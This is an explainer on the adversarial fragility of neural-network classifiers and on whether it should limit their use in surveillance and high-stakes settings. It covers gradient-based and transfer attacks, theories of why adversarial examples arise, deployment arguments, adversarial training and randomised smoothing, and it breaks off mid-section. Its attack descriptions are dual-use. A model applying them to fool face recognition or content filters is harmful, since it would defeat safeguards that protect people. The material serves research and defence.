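# Whether the Adversarial Fragility of Neural Networks Should Limit Their Use in High-Stakes Settings and Surveillance

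## What does it mean to call a neural network adversarially fragile?

A machine-learning model is adversarially fragile if it does well on ordinary inputs but tends to fail on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers have studied this fragility mostly in neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current systems for processing text and recognising images, speech and faces. They have known since 2013 that a network can label nearly every photograph in a test collection correctly and still mislabel almost all of them after someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. They still disagree about how much this should count when an organisation decides whether to use a network for surveillance or where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because "fragile" covers several different measurements.

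### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of labels. An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for every label, and it outputs the label with the highest score. The computation depends on weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly each value affects the next stage. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. Ordinary training involves no opponent. It lowers the average loss on examples from one source, and developers then check accuracy on other examples from that source.

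*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. The input need not look like anything the model once handled correctly, and it need not look innocent. For example, a pirate might crop and re-film a pay-per-view boxing match so that a copyright filter misses it. Much of the technical literature uses a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is a correctly handled input plus a small change, called a perturbation, that alters the model's output. The narrow definition is popular because it is easy to measure (a tester needs only a dataset and a size limit), but Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers work under any such limit.

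Research on the adversarial fragility of neural networks began with a narrow kind, in which a small, deliberately chosen change to an input causes an error. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. A set of unrelated photographs, altered in this way, were all classified as "ostrich". On pictures of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. "Fragile" is therefore slightly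 misleading, because these networks can withstand heavy random noise and still fail when a small change is chosen to cause an error.

### The attack as a search problem

Finding that direction is an optimisation problem. Take an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and write $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for the perturbation $d$ that solves

$$\max_{d}\; L(x+d,\,y)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d\|\le\varepsilon .$$

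The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any single value. A common limit for small test images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Nobody could try every combination of 150,528 changes, but an attacker can use calculus to choose them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 150,528 slopes, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Developers use the same calculation in training to adjust the weights while holding the examples fixed, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The attacker computes the slopes, moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens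 and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single step is often enough. Its method sets $d=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which changes every value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its slope. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, it made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

A linear model shows how such small changes can matter so much. Suppose the score is a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Now change each value by 1/255, the smallest step the image file can record, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

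$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 5.9 .$$

If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, which gives $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.01/255\approx 0.015$. The worst combination of changes therefore has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one. To have the same typical effect, random noise would need to change each value by 388 brightness levels, but the file has only 256 levels.

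Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon mn$. The possible damage therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each one stays fixed. When they tried this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

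### What attackers know, what they want and how testers count errors

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the model's internals, and a black-box attack is made without it. A black-box attacker may be able to submit inputs and learn from the answers, perhaps only a limited number of times. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on their own model, then uses it against the model they cannot inspect. Szegedy and colleagues found that this works, though unevenly. Images of digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in a second, slightly smaller one, while examples made on the smaller network caused only a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. Random noise of greater size caused no errors in either.

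Attackers also differ in what they want. An attack is "targeted" if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. In systems that look for people or objects, evasion means making the system miss someone or something, and impersonation means making it take one person for another. Impersonating a chosen individual is a targeted attack. For image classifiers, targeted attacks need only a modestly larger change to the input than untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured this difference at a range of image resolutions and found that it shrank as resolution rose. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

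Clean error is the share of ordinary inputs a network gets wrong, and attacked error is the share it gets wrong when an attacker has chosen the inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report both for a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its clean error was about 5%, and its attacked error under the 8/255 limit was 100%. One of the most robust networks in their comparison still had an attacked error of about 29%.

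A neural network is adversarially fragile if, under a stated threat model, its error rate is far higher on attacked inputs than on clean ones. The claim is indefinite without the threat model, because the same network will have a higher error rate if the attacker can change inputs more or knows more about the network. The measured error rate on attacked inputs is a lower bound, since testers count an input as safe when their attack programs fail to break it, and a stronger program might succeed. Because this rate covers only attacked inputs, it doesn't measure how many inputs anyone will attack.

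### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still do not agree on why neural networks are adversarially fragile, as Salvatore and colleagues note in their review of the proposed explanations. The cause matters because it affects whether fragility can be removed without making the network less accurate. Better training might achieve this if fragility is an accident of training, but probably not if it comes from patterns that also make the network accurate.

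Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are fragile because they are nearly linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, so the arithmetic of the weighted sum carries over. The main evidence was the success of their one-step attack. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) later tested the assumption directly, using a method that finds exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a straight line through the input space. The networks were less linear in the attack direction than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the explanation needs. Attacks that take many small steps also beat the one-step version, though they would have no advantage on a truly linear surface. The arithmetic remains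 correct for linear models and is probably part of the explanation for deep ones, but it no longer looks like the full explanation.

**Predictive features that people do not see.** Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that ordinary data contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to predict the label but whose connection with it can be reversed by a small perturbation. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, perturbed it until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. Because the perturbations are invisible, the resulting pictures look mislabelled to a person, and a dog might carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, against 95.3% after training on the original data and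 10% for guessing. In a second version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so that the visible content pointed systematically to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify unaltered pictures.

This also accounts for transfer, since separately trained networks would pick up the same patterns. The explanation has held up better than near-linearity, though its scope has narrowed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hidden patterns, or non-robust features, are mostly not useful under training methods that do not rely on labels. In the worst of four training methods, non-robust features preserved about 31% of the accuracy that ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures gave, against 79% for robust ones. Non-robust features therefore look more like shortcuts specific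 to labelled training than general facts about the pictures.

Some adversarial examples do not use such patterns, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had left open. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, retrained the attacked network four times from different random starting points and checked whether each perturbation also shifted the outputs of these copies. Larger perturbations usually did. Very small ones often exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network, and the team calls these cases "adversarial bugs". When the team deliberately built bugs, by designing examples not to transfer, mild flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas examples from a standard attack kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

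**Ordinary test error in many dimensions.** Adversarial examples may just be the nearest of the errors that any imperfect model makes, with no special cause. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works out the geometry. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and random noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each of them moves the picture about 5.54. Suppose a model errs on 1% of such noisy copies and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The nearest error is then only 0.23 from the original picture, because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, and a plane that slices off even 1% of the surface has to pass near the centre. Real networks come close to this prediction. For one photograph with a 0.1% error rate in noise, the flat-boundary formula predicted an error at 0.246,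 and an attack found one at 0.189.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial task where they knew the true boundary between classes. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary and were hard cases for people too, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. So adversarial examples are not just more of the usual errors. But training with random noise removed most of them, which is roughly what one would expect if they came from the same source as the network's errors on noisy inputs.

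In a stronger form of the geometric argument, high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved that, for data spread over a high-dimensional sphere, any model's error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. Photographs are not distributed this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents the theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical cases by itself. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by shrinking the same pictures to several resolutions. As resolution rose, each class occupied a smaller share of the available space, contrary to what most such theorems assume, yet attacks kept getting easier. High dimension seems to matter, but for reasons the theorems do not capture.

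Two newer proposals focus on the network itself. Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of all images that a network confidently labels "cat". In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends through about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of any one class, so almost any picture is close to one the network would label "cat". More robust networks had smaller sets, but this is a correlation across 18 networks and does not show which causes the other.

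Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so small coordinated changes to many of them add up to a large change in one. In toy models with 100 features and 20 internal units, more overlap made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to produce vulnerability, but that vulnerability can also arise without it. The superposition explanation may be compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. In experiments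 on synthetic data, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that the features a network dropped under adversarial training were exactly the non-robust ones, which left fewer features to pack into the same space.

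## How does fragility become an argument against deployment?

An organisation could accept that a network has an attacked error of 100% and still decide to use it, so fragility counts against deployment only with a further premise. Critics of deployment have relied on different premises. The security argument starts from the attackers that a valuable system will attract. The epistemic argument concerns whether good test results still justify relying on a network known to be fragile. The burden-of-proof argument concerns who has to produce the evidence. The arguments also differ in the strength of their conclusions. An organisation might have to avoid the network altogether, use it only after certain tests, or use it only with a fallback, meaning a person, a second sensor or an older method that still works when the network fails.

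### The security version

Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, makes most of this argument:

1. High stakes attract attackers, because somebody gains when the system fails.
2. Adversarial fragility comes from the way networks learn, so developers cannot patch it as they would patch a programming mistake.
3. An organisation that deploys a network in a high-stakes setting therefore creates a new target, which attackers can hit and the organisation cannot fully repair.
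4. Nobody should create such a target unless the benefits outweigh the damage that attacks would do.

Comiter names content filters, military systems and police technology among the areas most exposed. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. The participants expected attacks mainly where defeating a model would bring criminals money or give a state a strategic advantage. Most attacks known by then had taken place in research settings, so this was largely a forecast of how attackers would behave.

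The claim that developers cannot patch the weakness rests on a contrast with ordinary software. A software flaw usually comes from a mistake by a programmer or user, and whoever finds the mistake can correct it. Comiter traces adversarial fragility to learning from data. A training set is finite, while an attacker can alter an input in endless ways that the set never covered. Musser and colleagues argue more cautiously that repairing a model may require expensive retraining, which can worsen its performance on ordinary inputs, and that sometimes no repair may be feasible. If defences improved enough, the claim would be false and the argument against deployment would fail.

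Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker can deceive a network just by controlling what it is shown, without the unauthorised access that the classical definition of a security breach involves. In one experiment they describe, rotating a revolver in a scene made a vision system label it a mousetrap.

Secrecy offers only limited protection. The Belfer Center report gives the example of a military system that identifies enemy aircraft from their radar signatures. Even without stealing the system's data, the enemy can record signatures from its own aircraft, train a similar model and use it to prepare a transfer attack. When many organisations buy the same model, one successful attack may work against all of them.

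The "new target" step is weaker than it looks, because human analysts were already targets. In the Second World War, the Allies fooled German reconnaissance with inflatable tanks. An army that replaces its photo analysts with a network swaps one target for another, so the argument depends on whether the network is easier to fool. Comiter thinks it is, since the Allies had to build something that looked like a tank, while a few stray marks may be enough to fool a network.

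For fragility to count against deployment, a successful attack also has to do harm. On a social network that filters extremist content automatically, the worst an attack can do is make the filter useless, which Comiter regards as no worse than having no filter. This assumes that the company has not dismissed the moderators who would otherwise have done the work. Some attacks may even protect people. Comiter observes that glasses designed to defeat face recognition could help a kidnapper escape the police, but could also help a Uighur Muslim avoid surveillance by the Chinese government.

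Comiter does not conclude that organisations should avoid neural networks. The Belfer Center report proposes an "AI suitability test", which an adopter would carry out before building a system. It has five questions:

- *Value:* What does the system add? The adopter should be able to defend its answer to an auditor.
- *Ease of attack:* How hard would an attack be? It is easier if the training data are public or if an attacker could assemble something similar.
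- *Damage:* How likely is an attack, and what would follow from it? Adopters might hire people to play the attacker and see what they can do.
- *Opportunity cost:* What would society lose if nobody used the system?
- *Alternatives:* Could a method without AI do a similar job at a similar cost?

A test can lead to full automation, a mixture of AI and human work, or no AI at all. Comiter also proposes testing systems already in use and taking some of the most vulnerable offline until their operators have updated them. Regulators would publish guidance on the tests, and after an attack they might treat a company more leniently if it had made an honest effort to test its system.

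The test has no rule for combining the five answers. Comiter asks adopters to weigh them and accepts that a system's value is subjective, so two honest assessors could reach opposite decisions about the same system. The question about damage also combines the likelihood of an attack with its consequences, although an adopter may know a lot about the consequences and almost nothing about the likelihood. The test is therefore more useful for identifying what adopters need to find out than for making the decision.

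The security version of the argument supports refusing to deploy a system at all only when either attacks would be easy and very damaging and no safeguard could contain the damage, or a good alternative exists. In other high-stakes cases, it supports deployment with a fallback. Waltzman and Szayna recommend giving a human operator a continuous view of the system's behaviour and a manual override, and requiring regular interaction so that the operator doesn't become complacent. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, suggests requiring a person to approve the output for certain decisions before anything else happens.

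These safeguards are better suited to impersonation than to evasion. If a face recognition system mistakes a passer-by for a wanted person, it produces an alert, and an officer can compare the two faces. If it misses the wanted person, there is no alert for the officer to approve or override. A fallback against evasion has to look for the same people independently of the network, which costs much more.

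### The epistemic version

The epistemic version would apply even if nobody ever attacked the system:

1. Users rely on a network in new cases because it did well in tests.
2. Good test results justify this only if users have reason to think that whatever produced those results will keep working.
3. Adversarial examples show that a network can do well in tests while using features other than those its users suppose.
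4. Users who do not know which features a network uses cannot tell when those features will stop working.
5. Good test results alone therefore do not justify relying on a network where errors are costly.

Waltzman and Szayna similarly write that operators may know what a system was supposed to learn but cannot be sure what it has learned. Some examples from medicine involve no attacker. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details such as hooks at the edges of the images. They also cite a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified specialists during development but could not grade many images in a field study in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

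Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason users need. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if the believer cannot explain the process. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies this to machine learning as "computational reliabilism", the view that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable. The main rival view requires transparency for justification, meaning that someone must be able to show how the algorithm's internal workings produce its outputs. Durán and Formanek had earlier defended computational reliabilism in *Grounds for trust* (2019) for "epistemically opaque" processes, where a person cannot access and survey every step of the justification. Large neural networks are opaque in this sense even to their developers, but for a reliabilist this does not rule out relying on them.

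Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, replies that reliability, meaning a high proportion of correct outputs, is not enough. Vandenburgh argues that to trust an output, users must be in a position to know that it is correct. Knowledge requires that a belief be formed for the right reasons and that it would still be correct if circumstances were somewhat different. In a hospital where nearly all the X-rays with hooks at the edge come from patients with pneumonia, a model that relies on hooks would be right about almost every patient. On Vandenburgh's account, its users still wouldn't know that any particular patient was ill, because the model would have given the same answer for a healthy patient whose X-ray had a hook.

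But it is not obvious which features are the "right" ones. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Buckner connects this problem with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain future date or blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet only "green" seems a sensible basis for prediction. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice features that predict well. A network has no such history, and the features it uses may fit a test set just as well as the ones its users have in mind. But Quine's answer does not show that features people fail to notice are bad. Buckner's examples include protein folding, where the AlphaFold network beat the best analytical models on 40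 of 43 test proteins, possibly by using patterns too complex for people to grasp.

Buckner argues that some of the features exploited by adversarial examples may be artefacts rather than real patterns in the world or random noise. Artefacts are regular patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. The Doppler effect, for example, can lead a naive listener to think that a passing train's horn changes pitch, but forecasters who understand the effect use it to measure how fast weather is moving. Similarly, when engineers approximate a signal containing a sudden jump by adding smooth waves together, a false peak appears that shows correctly where the jump is but gives the wrong height. If a heart signal were processed this way, the peak could help to measure the heart rate, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could lead to serious mistakes. So discovering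 that a network uses unexpected features is a reason to investigate them, but it does not settle whether the network is fit for a given purpose.

Freiesleben and Grote offer a way to state what an investigation would have to establish. They define robustness as stability in one thing, such as a network's performance, when something else changes, such as the conditions in which it works. Write $T$ for the performance in the original conditions and $T_m$ for the performance after someone changes the conditions to $m$. The network is robust over a range of conditions $D$, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

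$$d(T,\,T_m)\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } m \text{ in } D,$$

where $d$ measures the size of the difference. Suppose that a network has a 5% error rate in tests and that its users would tolerate a rise of two percentage points. If its error rate stays below 7% on every scanner in a hospital group, it is robust over those scanners. The same network may have an attacked error of 100%, in which case it is not robust over small adversarial perturbations. Freiesleben and Grote consider it pointless to demand robustness over all possible conditions, because there are always some in which performance drops. They treat good results on data like the training data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

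The epistemic version of the argument therefore supports deploying a network after it passes tests that cover the changes users expect to meet. It would rule out deployment only if no test could supply the missing reason to trust the network. That would be true of an opaque network if justification required transparency, but not if reliability were enough.

### Is a network reliable if it works on the inputs it actually meets?

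A reliabilist can object that the epistemic version judges networks by the wrong inputs. A kitchen thermometer that would melt in a furnace is still a reliable kitchen thermometer. Similarly, a network that is right about nearly all the inputs it receives seems reliable, even if someone could construct others that it would get wrong.

This reply succeeds where nobody has a reason to construct such inputs. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of an epidemiologist who uses machine learning to estimate how a virus is spreading and may not need to worry about adversarial attacks at all. Adversarial examples may still suggest that the model uses odd features, but the epidemiologist can look for the resulting errors in ordinary data.

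Testing before deployment is a weaker guide to reliability where people respond to the system, because deployment gives them a motive to change what the network receives. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for predicting loan defaults that at first treated different groups fairly. After a few months it was assigning higher interest rates to marginalised groups, because more privileged applicants had learned how to game it. The model had been reliable at first, but the population's behaviour had since changed. A network that screens travellers or searches for wanted people faces a similar problem, since some of the people it is meant to catch will try to defeat it.

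The reply also requires users to know what inputs the network will receive. Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness, which counts every condition in the chosen range equally, with methods that weight each condition by its probability. A severe failure under a rare condition can make a network fail the robustness test while barely changing its weighted average. They argue that people evaluating a model overall often lack the information needed to assign these probabilities. Users who want to set aside the worst case therefore need evidence that it is rare, and a good score on old data does not provide that evidence.

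### How easily can attackers fool people?

Another reply is that human judgement is also fallible, yet institutions rely on it. If the same kind of perturbation also misleads people, fragility alone is not a reason to prefer people to networks.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 volunteers. They created perturbations designed to make ten image networks misclassify pictures, for example by classifying a cat as a dog. Each network had an added stage that imitated the blurring in the human eye. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which was noticeable but didn't change what the picture showed to someone with time to look. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that limited further visual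 processing. The volunteer then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

Any added pattern might make a picture harder to recognise, so the team also showed pictures with the same perturbation added upside down. Of the 35 volunteers who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on those with the upside-down perturbation. In another condition, both options were wrong, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane. Volunteers picked the option favoured by the perturbation more often than chance would predict, so the perturbations were influencing what people thought they saw.

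The effect on people was much smaller than the effect on networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of the same design, in which error rates were about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the attack than with the upside-down control. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to create the perturbations.

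Viewers with no time limit generally recognised the pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust when they have time to look. They also consider it possible that people remain vulnerable, but that attacks designed on networks without such connections fail to expose the weakness.

Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations slightly influenced people even when the changes were small and participants had unlimited time. They showed participants two nearly identical versions of one picture and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. Participants chose the version that networks rated as more cat-like only about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The question did not ask what the picture showed, so participants were not mistaking one object for another.

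*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a stronger result. The researchers used adversarially trained networks to create perturbations, then showed people the altered pictures for 200 milliseconds. At the largest perturbation size in their main experiments, which typically changed each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, around 90% of people's answers did not match the original category. When the perturbation was aimed at a particular one of nine categories, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

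Whether these people were deceived is debatable. If a perturbation makes a picture of a dog look like a bird to most viewers, perhaps it has turned the picture into one of a bird. A few months earlier, Wichmann and Geirhos had argued in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) that proper adversarial examples for people were exceedingly unlikely to exist. They meant small perturbations that could make people see any picture, such as one of bananas, as any chosen object, such as a crocodile. The results of Gaziv and colleagues are evidence against this claim if a change of 20 brightness steps is small, but not if "small" means the eight steps common in tests of networks.

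The comparison with people refutes the simple argument that any process an attacker can mislead is unfit for high-stakes use, since that standard would also rule out human guards. It does not show that networks and people are equally risky. An attacker can prepare a white-box attack on a network and check that it works before using it, which no one can do with a guard's brain. Copies of a network also share their weaknesses, while a disguise that fools one guard may not fool the next.

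These differences are also a reason to use people and networks together. Perturbations made using ordinary networks barely affect people, so someone who looks at the picture will often notice the network's mistake. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that this protection could weaken against attacks made using adversarially trained networks, because those attacks can also mislead people, at least when the perturbation is large.

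### The burden-of-proof version

The remaining version is about what to do when the evidence is incomplete:

1. Deploying a network in a high-stakes setting exposes people to risks that they did not choose.
2. Whoever imposes a risk on others has to show that it is acceptable.
3. Because networks are adversarially fragile, good results on ordinary inputs do not show this.
4. An organisation should therefore not deploy a network in such a setting until it has produced evidence about attacks as well.

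Comiter comes close to this position when he asks adopters to be ready to justify the value of their systems. But his test also includes what would be lost by not using a system, so it does not place the whole burden on the adopter.

When nobody knows how likely an attack is, the security version doesn't settle the dispute between an adopter who thinks attacks improbable and a critic who thinks them probable, while the burden-of-proof version requires the adopter to wait. One reason for making the adopter wait is that the adopter can usually test the system and the people exposed to it cannot. Another is that mistakes are hard to reverse. Herpig warns that machine learning could become so widespread that securing it afterwards would be virtually impossible. Musser and colleagues expect that organisations unable to patch a model will often leave it online with its known flaws, partly because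 removing one component can have unpredictable effects on the rest of a complex system.

The conclusion is that a model can be deployed after testing, but whether this is practical depends largely on how strong the evidence has to be. The error rate measured under attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so an adopter who had to show that attacks were impossible could almost never deploy. A workable rule has to specify which attacks the tests must cover and how much extra error is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote make the acceptable amount depend on the use, and would allow much less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

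Critics of this version of the argument can object that holding a system back also carries risks. If a hospital waits two years for better evidence about attacks, some patients may die of illnesses that the network would have found. The objection is strongest where the people who bear the risk also benefit, as with a patient whose doctor uses a network to read a scan, who may gain from it and can perhaps refuse. A passer-by whom a police camera mistakes for a suspect gains little from being scanned and usually cannot refuse, so the police need stronger evidence than the hospital does to justify using their system.

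## Can the weakness be removed?

The security argument against deployment depends on developers being unable to repair adversarial fragility. A full repair would lower a network's error rate under the attacks it will face to about its error rate on unaltered inputs, without unacceptable drawbacks. Researchers have made real progress against small perturbations of images, but nobody has achieved a full repair, and many apparent repairs failed as soon as someone attacked them seriously.

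### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, makes the attack part of the training process. Instead of minimising the average loss on ordinary examples, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+d,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples. This is a minimax problem, in which the inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation and the outer minimum is the developer's search for weights that withstand it. In practice, a program alternates between the two, typically running ten steps of a gradient attack on each batch of training pictures, then adjusting the weights so that the altered pictures get their correct labels. The next batch needs a new attack because the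 weights have changed.

Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with conventionally trained ones. Where figures existed for a conventional model of exactly the same design, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean inputs, depending on the dataset. The account by Ilyas and colleagues would predict some loss of this kind, since adversarial training discourages a network from using features that are predictive but easy to reverse.

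Developers also have to choose in advance which attacks to defend against, and attackers can use others. In their critique of defence research, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended network then available for handwritten digits, which could withstand limited changes to every pixel. By altering the background as much as they liked while leaving the digit readable, they could make the network misclassify every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked. It typically took six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the network.

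Training on more realistic attacks would help, but these can be very slow to generate. An attacker who alters a malicious program, for example, has to produce a file that still runs. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that this took about 45 seconds per file, against 0.002 seconds for an attack that only changed the numbers describing the file. The paper also tested whether training on the faster, unrealistic attacks would protect against realistic ones. This training worked well for detecting the traffic of hijacked computers, helped only a little with text classification, and failed for malware.

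### Guarantees from random noise

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which takes a consensus of a network's outputs on altered copies of the input (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise from a normal distribution to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on them, and outputs the most common label.

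Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a noisy copy receives the most common label and the second most common one. Let $F$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that $F(0.99)\approx 2.33$ because a normal variable has a 99% chance of falling below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The winning label cannot change under any perturbation whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is below

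$$R=\frac{s}{2}\big(F(p_A)-F(p_B)\big).$$

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the picture a distance $r$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, by $r/s$ standard deviations. If $r$ is small compared with $s$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes stay the same. In the worst case, the boundaries between labels are flat and at right angles to the movement. Then $F(p_A)$ falls by $r/s$ while $F(p_B)$ rises by $r/s$, and the two values are equal when $r=R$.

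With $s=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is $0.25\times(2.33+2.33)\approx 1.16$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers any change to a single colour value, but not turning one pixel from black to white, which changes three values by 1 each and has a length of $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a common image size, the guarantee covers only about three quarters of one brightness step per value. A sticker on a road sign would be far outside it.

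Developers can increase $s$, but heavier noise makes pictures harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$. They also have to run the network many times for each input, and because they estimate the probabilities from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate guarantees only that the network's answer is stable, even if that answer is wrong. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) takes the view in its title, and the arithmetic above supports it for any attacker who can make a visible change.

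### A history of broken defences

Many other defences looked much better than adversarial training until someone designed an attack for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All were meant to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning they hid or scrambled the slopes an attacker follows without removing the errors. For example, a defence might clean up each picture with a filter through which nobody can compute a slope.

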